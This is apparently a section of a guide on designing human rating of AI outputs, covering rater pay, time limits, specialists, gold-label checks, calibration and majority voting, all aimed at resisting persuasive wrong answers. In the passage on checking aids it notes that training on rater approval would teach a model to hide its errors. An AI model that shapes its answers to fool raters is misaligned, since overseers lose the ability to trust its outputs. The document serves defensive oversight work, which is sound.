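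If the same rater checks correctness and gives an overall score, the correctness questions should probably come first. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores reflected errors more closely when raters had just checked for them. Lai and colleagues cite a study of essay raters that recommends giving the overall score first. That order may protect the rater's spontaneous impression, but a developer worried about persuasion has little reason to protect it.

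## Set the time, expertise and tools raters need

A checkable question only helps if raters do the checking. Checking takes effort, and raters usually face no penalty for accepting a wrong answer, so it may be sensible for them to accept fluent answers unchecked. A developer can change this by making checking easier or rewarding it more.

### When checking is worth a rater's while

Suppose a rater earns a bonus B for each correct verdict and a share w of the outputs is wrong. Accepting everything gives a correct verdict 1 − w of the time. Checking raises that to a, but takes t minutes of the rater's time, which is worth v per minute to them. Checking then pays if

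B × (a − (1 − w)) > v × t

Suppose raters earn a 50-cent bonus for each correct rating, are right 95 per cent of the time after checking, and value their time at $15 an hour. If a fifth of the outputs are wrong, checking earns them an average of 7.5 cents more per output than approving everything, so it pays only if it takes less than 18 seconds. If half are wrong, the limit is 54 seconds. Without a bonus, only conscience or fear of dismissal would make raters check.

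*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants picked which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was normally wrong a fifth of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants followed.

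- Difficulty: with no explanation, people followed more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones.
- Effort of checking: highlighting the AI's path on the maze made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but reduced over-reliance in large ones. Listing the same path in words ("left, up, right") worked less well than highlighting it, and apparently no better than giving no explanation.
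- Obvious errors: when the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion.
- Reward: raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze reduced over-reliance. In the same experiment, the highlighted path had more than twice as large an effect on the paper's statistical scale (2.47 against 0.93).

These explanations helped more than most of those described earlier, probably because a wrong path always ran through a wall, which anyone following it could see. The fluent argument for 45 km/h contains no such visible error, and training on approval would teach a model to hide one. The developer's software should therefore supply the aid where it can, for instance by marking exact quotations or running tests. It can also make the model show its working in fixed fields, such as total distance and total time, which are quicker to check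 than a paragraph.

Paying raters for correct verdicts requires gold labels. If only a tenth of the items have them, the bonus on each labeled item must be ten times as large to give the same incentive. Paying raters to agree with one another doesn't require gold labels, but it rewards a rater for accepting an answer that they expect to fool the other raters. No bonus helps if raters can't do the check, which may be why the raters in the DeepMind study followed wrong verdicts even when accuracy could double their pay.

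An "I cannot tell" button gives raters an alternative to guessing. If a correct verdict earns 50 cents, a wrong one nothing and "I cannot tell" 35 cents, raters earn more on average by pressing the button whenever they are less than 70 per cent sure. But a rater who could reach 95 per cent by checking gains an average of only 12.5 cents over pressing the button, so a generous payment for "I cannot tell" will also tempt raters to skip checks they could have done.

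### How much time is enough

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers gave them 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and nobody could move on early. For eight students, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. People rejected 48 per cent of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. They rejected about a tenth of the other predictions at every time limit. The extra time seems to have helped them find errors without making them more suspicious in general.

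Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had 316 people work on logic puzzles about medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time and an inferior or wrong one otherwise. Half the participants saw a 60-second countdown but could keep working after it ended.

| When people saw the advice | Timer | Seconds per puzzle | Inferior or wrong advice followed | Accuracy score |
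|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | No | 76 | 41% | 77% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 41 | 59% | 74% |
| After their own answer | No | 79 | 36% | 79% |
| After their own answer | Yes | 55 | 44% | 76% |

The timer hardly changed accuracy, because following good advice is the quickest way to get the right answer. But it raised over-reliance by 18 points when the advice appeared with the puzzle.

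Raters under time pressure may not notice that they are relying more on AI advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI advice in pathology, average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 under time pressure, while average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5.

More time doesn't always help. Parrish and colleagues piloted their debates about 5,000-word stories with time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and found almost no difference in accuracy. Reading such a story takes about 20 minutes, so an extra minute didn't give raters time for a new kind of check. In the student experiment, 15 extra seconds were enough to consider ten facts about a student properly. Extra time probably stops helping once raters have finished every check they know how to do, and helps little if it is too short for the next useful check.

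No single time limit suits all tasks. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, judges had 45 seconds per maths solution. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI agents on freelance projects, allowed evaluators 20 minutes per project, or 30 to compare two. Those limits were ample because the agents' work often had glaring errors, but according to the paper, evaluation will probably take longer as the work improves. A developer can let raters judge a set of gold-labelled outputs without a limit, see how long they take to reject the convincing wrong ones, and set the limit above nearly all of those times. The developer should repeat this for each new model.

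If time is scarce, raters can spend more of it where mistakes are most likely. Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 when it was confident. In their second experiment, this did not clearly improve overall performance, but when people could see the AI's confidence, it helped them reject wrong predictions the AI was unsure about. This approach does not protect against mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

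### Pay per item is also a time limit

Paying raters per item can hurry them even without a timer. Parrish and colleagues paid judges 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for a correct answer to discourage guessing. A judge who spent 90 seconds on each question and got 65 per cent right would earn $16.40 an hour. One who guessed after 20 seconds would get half right but earn $63 an hour for as long as the questions lasted. The pay therefore still rewarded quick guessing, although most judges didn't do it and the researchers removed people who failed too many easy items.

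Pay per item may also favour approval over rejection. According to *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters gave high scores to AI answers faster than low ones. This may be because good answers are easier to judge, but a rater who takes longer to justify a low score still earns less per hour for giving it.

Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, and a bonus on gold-labelled items rewards checking. It is best to use both from the start, because hurried habits can persist. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once they had worked with the timer, they kept hurrying after it was removed.

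### What specialists notice

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares how two clinically trained annotators and 94 members of the public judged the same AI replies to people in distress. Among other things, they looked for endorsement, where a reply agrees with the user's interpretation of events or moral judgment of someone else. Endorsement can reinforce a harmful belief while sounding kind.

By majority vote, the public missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both specialists had marked. This 40 per cent miss rate is the closest equivalent to a false acceptance rate. The public reported endorsement in only 14 per cent of the cases where both specialists saw none. They also found friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style ones, although the friend-style replies endorsed users' views more, so asking the public for an overall rating would have hidden the problem.

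The specialists were also an imperfect standard. Their agreement on endorsement was only 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the 30 instances are the ones on which they agreed. Two AI judges matched the specialists' average scores better (0.63 and 0.65) than the public's average did (0.41), so a well-tested AI judge may be a cheaper way to find this flaw.

Other comparisons are less direct. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants' ratings of how actionable an answer was did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and imperfect. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten members of the public rated the same answers to medical questions. The doctors scored accuracy and potential harm, and the public scored clarity, trustworthiness and how easy the advice was to act on.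 This division makes sense for a rating protocol, since patients can say whether they understood an answer but often not whether it was safe. However, a difference between the groups' scores could come from what each group was asked to rate rather than from expertise.

None of these studies tested whether specialists are harder to persuade or just know more. Indirect evidence favours the second explanation. The veterinary radiologists described earlier followed an AI's mistakes, and in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten scholars set out to check an AI system's citations without being asked. If knowledge is what protects specialists, they should lose most of that protection just outside their field, perhaps without noticing.

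A developer can test this by having specialists and general raters judge convincing wrong answers, with and without justifications, from the specialists' own field and a neighbouring one. If justifications fool specialists as often as general raters in the neighbouring field, the developer should match raters to questions by narrow subject, not by degree or job title.

### When experts disagree

On some questions, even specialists in the right field can't supply a dependable gold label. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two research proposals on AI safety. Human experts match the labels on its 92 pairs an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model matched them 60 per cent of the time.

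The 77 per cent figure comes from unusually clear cases. Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers score 135 proposals written by a model. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. After they discussed their scores in pairs and revised them, overall agreement with researchers outside the pair was no higher, at 49 per cent. It reached 68 per cent only where the researcher was strongly confident after discussion, which was true of fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. For the final test, the team required both strong confidence and a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale.

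Suppose each pair has a truly better proposal and experts make independent errors, each choosing correctly with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77 per cent implies that each expert is right about 87 per cent of the time, and agreement of 53 per cent implies about 62 per cent. A perfect judge would therefore match the labels in *TASTE* about 87 per cent of the time. If experts share mistakes, their accuracy is lower than their agreement suggests.

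More time would remove only some of the disagreement. Baig and colleagues traced 17 per cent of it to a researcher misreading the proposal and 9 per cent to a researcher not knowing of earlier work. Another 44 per cent came from researchers expecting different experimental results or disagreeing about what mattered. Researchers also sometimes rated proposals outside their area, and the paper recommends using narrower specialists in future.

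A LessWrong commenter objected that experts in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The published timings confirm this, yet the work took about 90 expert hours, or roughly one hour for each pair in the final test. When experts disagree on questions like these, developers should record the split instead of treating one side as correct.

### What tools can expose

A tool can make a check possible that a rater could not do by thinking, but each one leaves some errors hidden.

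| Tool | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Slips in arithmetic | A wrong method: the midpoint of 30 and 60 really is 45 |
| Web search | False or outdated facts, invented sources | A faulty step between true facts, or a mistake that many websites repeat |
| Running code | Crashes and wrong results on the inputs tried | Failures on inputs that nobody tries, and many security flaws |
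| Full source text | Invented quotations, missing context, claims that the source contradicts | Mistakes in the source itself, and anything raters have no time to find |

Raters also need to know how to use the tool. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, incorrect programs passed raters' own simple tests, so running code can give false reassurance. A developer could supply a set of difficult inputs, including empty and very large ones, instead of relying on each rater to invent them. Search needs similar care. Search results alone did not clearly help raters in the DeepMind study, and a search engine that puts an AI-written answer first may repeat the mistake under review.

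Raters who have access to a long source do better with a guide to it. In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges' accuracy without excerpts was 63 to 70 per cent, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Excerpts that judges could click to see in context raised it to between 72 and 74 per cent.

### One budget spent three ways

Suppose a developer has $6,000 to judge outputs, a fifth of which are wrong. Suppose also that general raters cost $15 an hour and take two minutes per output, while specialists cost $90 an hour and take 20 minutes with full tools. In a mixed design, general raters see every output first and can press "I cannot tell" to send it to a specialist. This example assumes they do so for half of the outputs they would have misjudged and a tenth of those they would have judged correctly.

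| | Quick general raters | Slow specialists | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per output | $0.50 | $30 | $6.50 |
| Outputs judged | 12,000 | 200 | 923 |
| False acceptance rate | 45% | 12% | 26% |
| False rejection rate | 20% | 10% | 12% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 12% | 3% | 7% |

The quick ratings can mislead a developer comparing two models, even with 6,000 verdicts on each. Suppose the second model is right just as often as the first, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so general raters accept 55 per cent of them. Its approval rate would be 75 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the first. Because the margin of error is only about 1.6 points, the developer would confidently choose the second model, though it is no more accurate. Specialists are less likely to be fooled, but 100 verdicts per model leave a margin of error of about 12 points, so the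 developer would miss most real improvements.

The mixed design depends on raters knowing when they are out of their depth, and a persuasive answer can keep them from noticing. If they passed on to specialists only a tenth of the outputs they would have misjudged, the same share as for the rest, false acceptance would be about 42 per cent, only slightly lower than with quick ratings alone. Before paying for specialists, the developer should test the button on gold-labelled outputs and count how many of the convincing wrong ones raters pass on.

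## Train raters and check them with known-answer items

A developer can mix known-answer items, which are outputs with an established correct rating, into the ordinary work so that raters can't tell which ones are checks. These items can teach raters as well as test them. The usual kind catches carelessness, but a careful rater can still be misled by a persuasive argument.

### From entry test to removal

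1. Entry test. Candidates judge outputs with gold labels, and the developer admits those above a pass mark. For *MultiProSE* (2025), a collection of Arabic texts labelled for sentiment and emotion, 15 candidates sat an exam with a pass mark of 70 per cent in both tasks, and the three best got the job.
2. Practice with explanations. Recruits judge more outputs and learn each time whether they were right, and why. For *QA-Align* (2021), they went through three practice rounds with detailed feedback before the researchers chose six of the best.
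3. Discussion. Raters who disagree on a practice item show each other the step or passage that decided their verdict. This can reveal that they read the criteria differently, but it doesn't guarantee better judgment. The safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed no better with outsiders after discussing their scores.
4. Hidden items during the work.
5. Feedback in both directions. The developer tells raters about their mistakes, and raters report unclear instructions. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists both among the standard remedies for poor ratings.
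6. Retraining or removal. Raters who fall below the mark repeat the practice, and leave if they fall below it again.

Meta used much of this cycle for Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons of AI answers by 3,603 people in five countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that every rater did ten practice tasks and that 9.4 per cent of the practice tasks were attention tests, in which only one answer was relevant to the request. In one test, a user wanted an essay for a school science project, and the other answers were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Raters who failed two tests had to leave, and a group of 500 could not start the real work until it had passed 85 per cent of its tests.

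The company removed more than 350 raters for failing several checks. But at a rate of 9.4 per cent, ten practice tasks would include only about one attention test per person, so few people can have failed two during practice. Other checks probably account for many of the removals. Raters had to explain 28 per cent of their choices in the main phase, and auditors looked for poor, copied or AI-written explanations.

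### Feedback during the work

A known-answer item is called "visible gold" if the rater sees the correct answer right after responding. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* with people drawing boxes around faces in photographs. The score was the average overlap between the drawn boxes and the correct ones, from 0 to 100, with a missed face counting as zero.

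| Visible gold | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.7 |
| At the start only | 75.5 |
| About one task in five throughout | 75.5 |
| Often at first, then rarely | 75.7 |
| The same, with extra items after a failure, bonuses, blocking and a running score | 79.3 |

When the known-answer items came only at the start, quality declined as people did more tasks, just as it did without any items. It held steady when the items continued. The pattern that began with frequent items kept quality steady with 11 items in 100 tasks instead of 20. Warning people that poor work would exclude them from future tasks worked about as well as offering them a bonus.

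The final version raised the score by 5.6 points without slowing people down. It also blocked anyone who failed three items in a row and had a low average, and many people left early whenever visible gold was in use, so part of the gain may come from weak workers leaving rather than from the others learning. The gain also may not carry over to persuasive text, because nothing in the photographs was meant to convince workers that a wrong box was right.

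### Telling a 70 per cent rater from an 85 per cent one

Suppose a developer wants to keep raters who judge 85 per cent of items correctly and retrain those who manage 70 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of each kind of mistake. The number of items needed is

n ≈ [1.645 × (√(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.85 − 0.7)]² ≈ 80

The square roots measure how much luck affects each rater's score, and 1.645 is the point on a normal curve that leaves 5 per cent beyond it. Shorter tests make many more mistakes:

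| Items | Pass mark | 70% raters who pass | 85% raters who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 38% | 18% |
| 20 | 16 | 24% | 17% |
| 40 | 32 | 11% | 14% |
| 80 | 63 | 5% | 5% |

If a tenth of the work consists of known-answer items and each output takes three minutes, a rater needs 40 hours to complete 80 known-answer items. The developer can shorten this by putting 40 of them in a two-hour entry test. But only items with wrong outputs can be used to measure the false acceptance rate. Distinguishing a rater who accepts 30 per cent of wrong outputs from one who accepts 15 per cent takes 80 such items, and measuring false rejection requires additional items with right outputs.

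Few projects check individual raters this thoroughly. In an example from *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), five questions in every batch of 40 were checks, and the researchers discarded any batch with two or more failures, which removed 12 per cent of their data. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of known-answer items should equal the square root of the number of labels a rater provides, or 20 items for 400 labels. Researchers devised the rule for estimates such as the price of a product, and 20 items are too few to decide whether someone keeps their job.

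### Attention checks do not test resistance to persuasion

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that known-answer items should look like ordinary items and have answers that are certain. They asked 90 people to choose the safer of two AI answers to each of nine questions. Two of the questions were checks, and participants who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half the participants saw checks that looked like the other questions, while the rest saw checks that included an instruction to select a particular response.

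People who passed the ordinary-looking checks got 92.2 per cent of the other questions right, against 81.1 per cent for those who failed. With the instructed checks, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 per cent. So ordinary-looking checks seem better at identifying careful raters, though 45 people per version is a small sample. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that the bonus improved anyone's work.

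The paper's theory also suggests a limit to such bonuses. A rater who knows the pass mark has a reason to do just enough work to pass, and a longer, more precise test lets them reduce their effort closer to that minimum. With *n* items, the variance of the pass-or-fail result therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), whereas it would shrink exponentially if effort stayed fixed above the mark. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of items, or up to a hundred.

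They chose as checks the pairs on which a reward model was most certain, with a probability above 99.99 per cent. This is an easy way to find clear items but a bad way to find items with a persuasive wrong answer. A reward model learns from ratings, so an argument that misleads raters may also distort the model's scores. The model will then be either unsure about the pair, which excludes it from the checks, or confidently wrong, which gives it a false gold label.

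Choosing items on which experts agree has a milder version of the same problem. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) describes a project that used only tweets on which three expert linguists agreed perfectly, and discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 70 per cent of them right. Such items are likely to be easy. A rater who reads every word but always prefers the best-argued answer will pass the test about the Mediterranean cruise and still accept 45 km/h as the answer to the speed question.

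### Convincing items that do not teach raters to reject everything

The methods for building a test set also produce persuasive check items, though the developer should keep the two collections apart. The danger is that raters who keep meeting polished wrong answers will learn to distrust polish. To prevent this, a developer can use equal numbers of four kinds of item:

| | Polished | Plain or clumsy |
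|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40 km/h, with the hours worked out | "40 km/h", with no explanation |
| Wrong answer | 45 km/h, with the argument about the midpoint | "50 km/h", with no explanation |

Style then doesn't predict whether an answer is right, so raters gain nothing by judging on it. Feedback should point to the faulty step ("the car spends twice as long at 30 km/h") rather than give general advice such as "be more sceptical". Raters need equally specific explanations when they reject a right answer. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which feedback items worked best when they were spread evenly over the possible answers. They also cite a warning that the choice of training examples can bias raters.

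Half the hidden check items can be wrong without making the whole job look suspicious. If a fifth of the ordinary outputs are wrong and check items make up a tenth of the work, the overall share of wrong outputs rises only from 20 to 23 per cent.

To detect drift towards rejection, the developer has to track right and wrong items separately. Suppose raters accept 70 per cent of right items and 40 per cent of wrong ones before training:

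| After training | Right items accepted | Wrong items accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters have become more suspicious | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |
| Raters have become better judges | 72% | 25% | 1.26 |

False acceptance falls in both cases, but in the first row d′ is unchanged, so raters have only become less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. The developer should pool raters for this comparison, since one person's acceptance rate on 100 right items has a margin of error of about nine points. These designs are based on how the errors arise. The experiments on visible gold and on tying pay to checks used no convincing wrong answers, so they don't show how well such training works.

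### Warn raters about a particular bias

A short warning can help if it names the bias. In *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021) gave trainee teachers essays by learners of English, in versions that differed only in whether they had one or seven spelling mistakes per 100 words. In the first study, 51 trainees marked the badly spelled versions lower on five of six qualities that spelling should not affect, including how well the writer supported the argument.

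In the second study, 30 trainees first read that research had found teachers to be strongly influenced by spelling. Another 36 read only a request to judge fairly. The specific warning reduced the halo effect on three of the six qualities. For support of arguments, the gap between well and badly spelled versions was 0.07 points with the warning and 0.61 without it, on a four-level scale. (The published table seems to have two headings swapped, so these figures assume the order that fits the paper's statistical tests.) The other two reductions were smaller and would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing six qualities.

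The trainees marked the essays right after the warning, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. It may not last, because quality declined in the experiment with photographs when all the feedback came at the start, although fatigue could also explain that. A developer could repeat the warning at the start of each session and track the results on known-answer items.

General warnings look weaker. Raters in the DeepMind study followed wrong verdicts despite several reminders that the output might mislead them. A better warning might be "People accept more wrong answers when a confident explanation comes with them." Nobody seems to have tested whether this warning would make raters check the explanation or simply reject more answers.

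### Reward honest confidence

A rater is calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right on 70 per cent of the verdicts they call 70 per cent sure. Calibrated confidence helps a developer decide which outputs need a slower check. A common way to measure it is the Brier score,

(f − o)²

where f is the rater's stated probability that the answer is right, and o is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the rater's real belief is p, the score they should expect is

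p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term disappears only when raters state what they believe. Suppose a rater is 70 per cent sure of an answer and earns 50 cents × (1 − score). Stating 70 per cent earns 39.5 cents on average, stating 50 per cent earns 37.5 cents, and claiming certainty earns 35 cents. A small exaggeration, such as stating 80 per cent, costs only half a cent.

Calibration alone doesn't make a rater useful. If 70 per cent of the outputs are right, a rater who states 70 per cent for all of them is perfectly calibrated but can't tell them apart. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. A rater who splits the outputs into two equal groups, and correctly states 95 per cent for one and 45 per cent for the other, scores about 0.15.

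Persuasion damages calibration, so a developer should measure raters' calibration on items that include the model's argument. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people talked with an AI adviser about a question they were unsure of. Their average confidence rose from 21 to 76 on a 0–100 scale, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent.

### What raters learn from an adviser's record

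Feedback also teaches people how much to trust their adviser, and this can backfire. In the third experiment of their November 2026 study, Jones and colleagues measured trust on the fifth question, after the adviser had been either right or wrong on all of the first four. The adviser argued for a wrong answer to this question, which participants had earlier answered correctly with an average confidence of 95 per cent.

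Feedback protected people from the bad adviser but raised acceptance of the good adviser's one mistake from 38 to 67 per cent, an increase well outside the margin of error with roughly 50 people in each group. People had apparently learned which adviser to believe without learning how to check the argument.

Feedback only partly stopped people from following the bad adviser. In the first experiment, participants received feedback, yet 61 per cent still followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times when they felt unsure about the fifth question. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, 89 per cent followed the bad adviser and 90 per cent followed the one that had always been right. Participants rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), but this made no difference to whom they followed.

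The participants were psychology students who had five short conversations, so raters with months of experience may behave differently. But if raters judge a long run of outputs from one good model and learn each time that it was right, they may have stopped checking by the time it makes a mistake. A developer can reduce this risk by mixing outputs from several models, hiding the models' names and giving feedback about the reasoning.

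### When the check is at fault

Raters can recognise reused known-answer items, and Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that browser plug-ins can let raters alert one another to these items. Visible gold items leak fastest because they show raters the answer. The developer should retire an item after a set number of uses, or sooner if its pass rate climbs while the pass rate on new items stays level.

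Wrong gold labels. If a share e of the labels is wrong, a rater with true accuracy a on two-option items appears to score

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Wrong labels lower the best raters' scores most. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong, a rater who is right 95 per cent of the time appears to score 90.5 per cent, while one who is right 70 per cent of the time appears to score 68. The damage is worse if a persuasive argument fooled the person who set the label, because feedback will then teach raters to accept the same argument. The developer should let raters contest an item and should recheck any that the best raters often fail. Careful labels cost more; in *QA-Align*, an item with two independent labels and an arbitrator cost 82 cents, compared with 30 cents for a single label.

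Known-answer items should cover only questions that have a right answer, because otherwise protocol designers may mistake a rater's taste for an error. Liu and colleagues give the example of two acceptable answers to "What is the history of the bed?" A rater who prefers the less popular one has made no mistake. Raters for Community Alignment had instructions to follow their own opinions, so Zhang and colleagues could only check whether raters noticed irrelevant answers.

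A developer can check whether raters contradict themselves by showing them an output again after they have had time to forget it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions in PRISM, a collection in which people scored AI answers out of 100. When someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases. The paper reports that the median rater's scores differed this much in more than half of cases, which fits the overall rate only if a few consistent people supplied most of the pairs. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

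Such contradictions can have causes other than carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a rater had given the same exchange very different scores. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion about trivial content, and 14 to the rater weighing competing considerations differently each time. Only four looked like confusion about the task, such as careless reading. A rater who gives contradictory answers about whether 45 km/h is correct was wrong at least once, but contradictory ratings of tone may only mean that the question needs rewording.

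Removing inconsistent raters can also change the result. In PluriHarms, a collection of harmfulness ratings for requests, it reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests, because the more consistent raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Without gold labels, nobody can tell which verdicts were better. Repeating items also won't expose a rater who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" when the developer meant "informative", or one who accepts the argument for 45 km/h every time.

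## Combine several raters without multiplying a shared mistake

A developer can have several people judge each output and keep the majority verdict. This removes mistakes that raters make separately, such as misreading a number. But if most raters make the same mistake, the majority verdict is more likely to contain it than a single rater's verdict.

### What the jury theorem requires

The usual argument for majority voting is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) states it for an odd number of jurors who vote independently and are each right with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Later work relaxed these conditions. Jurors may differ in ability if their average probability of being right is far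 enough above one half, and their votes may be correlated if the average correlation is low enough.

A persuasive answer can violate the condition on p even when raters are good on average. Suppose each rater accepts an ordinary wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. A majority of five independent raters accepts it 32 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 accepts it 15 per cent of the time. If a persuasive wrong answer fools each rater 70 per cent of the time, a majority of five accepts it 84 per cent of the time and a majority of 25 accepts it 98 per cent of the time.

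The overall false acceptance rate can hide this. If a fifth of the wrong answers are persuasive, a single rater accepts 46 per cent of all wrong answers and a majority of five accepts 42 per cent. But the share of accepted wrong answers that are persuasive rises from 30 to 40 per cent. Training a model on the majority verdicts would reward ordinary mistakes less and persuasive ones more.

### How many raters a panel is worth

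Persuasion also makes raters less independent. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) describes a 1989 result by Boland and colleagues showing that one influential source can limit a group's accuracy no matter how many voters join. A justification can limit a rating panel's accuracy in the same way, because every rater reads it.

The effective number of raters is how many independent raters would carry as much information as the panel:

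effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between two raters' errors, with each verdict scored 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For two raters, r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong on the same outputs.

Suppose two raters are each wrong on 30 of 100 outputs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 9. If both are in fact wrong on 16, then

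r = (0.16 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 1/3

Five such raters are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, and twenty are equivalent to 2.7. The effective number stays below 1/r, which is 3 here, however large the panel is.

A panel of AI judges can lose most of the benefit of its size when the judges share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per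 cent of the time.

More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three recent models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, that each picked the better of two responses 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.4 independent judges. Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026), ten ratings from the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on the main set of items.

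Comparable figures for people are scarce. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 human labels for each item and estimated that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, depending on the collection of sentences. This estimate is probably too high, because the majority of the same 100 labels also served as the correct answer. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake counted as correct, so the estimate leaves out the kind of error that persuasion causes.

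Developers can measure r for their own raters by having several of them judge the same gold-labeled outputs. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items. Developers should calculate r separately for convincing wrong outputs, since raters may err independently on other outputs.

The effective number of judges measures how much information a panel carries, and a panel with a higher number can still be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones into a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time. The panel of three leading models was equivalent to only 1.4 judges, but its majority was right 93.3 per cent of the time. On a second set of questions, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0.

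### A majority of human fact-checkers

The DeepMind study of fact-checking provides an example with human raters. Individual raters without assistance judged 75.1 per cent of sentences correctly. Jain and colleagues report 80.6 per cent for the majority, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. If five independent raters were each right 75.1 per cent of the time on every sentence, their majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time.

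Ties, which the researchers counted as "inaccurate", may explain part of the shortfall. An appendix gives 84.7 per cent for what appears to be the same majority vote, so the shortfall could be closer to five points than nine.

Uneven difficulty probably explains much of the rest. Suppose raters are right 90 per cent of the time on five eighths of the sentences and can only guess on the others. A single rater is still right 75 per cent of the time. A majority of five is right on 99 per cent of the easier sentences but only half of the harder ones, or 81 per cent overall. The raters' errors are correlated because they are concentrated in the same sentences, even though no rater copied another or was misled by an argument.

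A similar total could arise if raters did well on most sentences and something misled nearly all of them on the rest. The difference matters to a developer because adding raters doesn't help on outputs where everyone guesses, and it makes the combined verdict more likely to be wrong where most people are misled. Votes on outputs that gold labels mark as wrong can help separate the two cases. If raters are guessing, the panels will mostly split, but if an error is persuasive, a large majority will vote to accept the output.

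Voting helped more in a follow-up in which raters saw search results and quotations. On the 280 sentences that the AI fact-checker was least sure about, individuals were right 75.1 per cent of the time and the majority 84.5 per cent. The quotations may have made raters' errors less alike, but the follow-up also used different sentences, and some of the raters had more practice.

### More raters or more time

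A panel of five costs five times as much as one rater, and the same money could instead pay one rater to spend longer. Arrhenius and Markström compare these options in a simple model where accuracy starts at 50 per cent and rises steadily with time. If one rater reaches 80 per cent in 30 minutes, three raters with ten minutes each reach 60 per cent, and their majority vote is right only 65 per cent of the time. In this model, three raters do better than one only if each learns more than twice as fast as someone working alone, perhaps because they share what they find.

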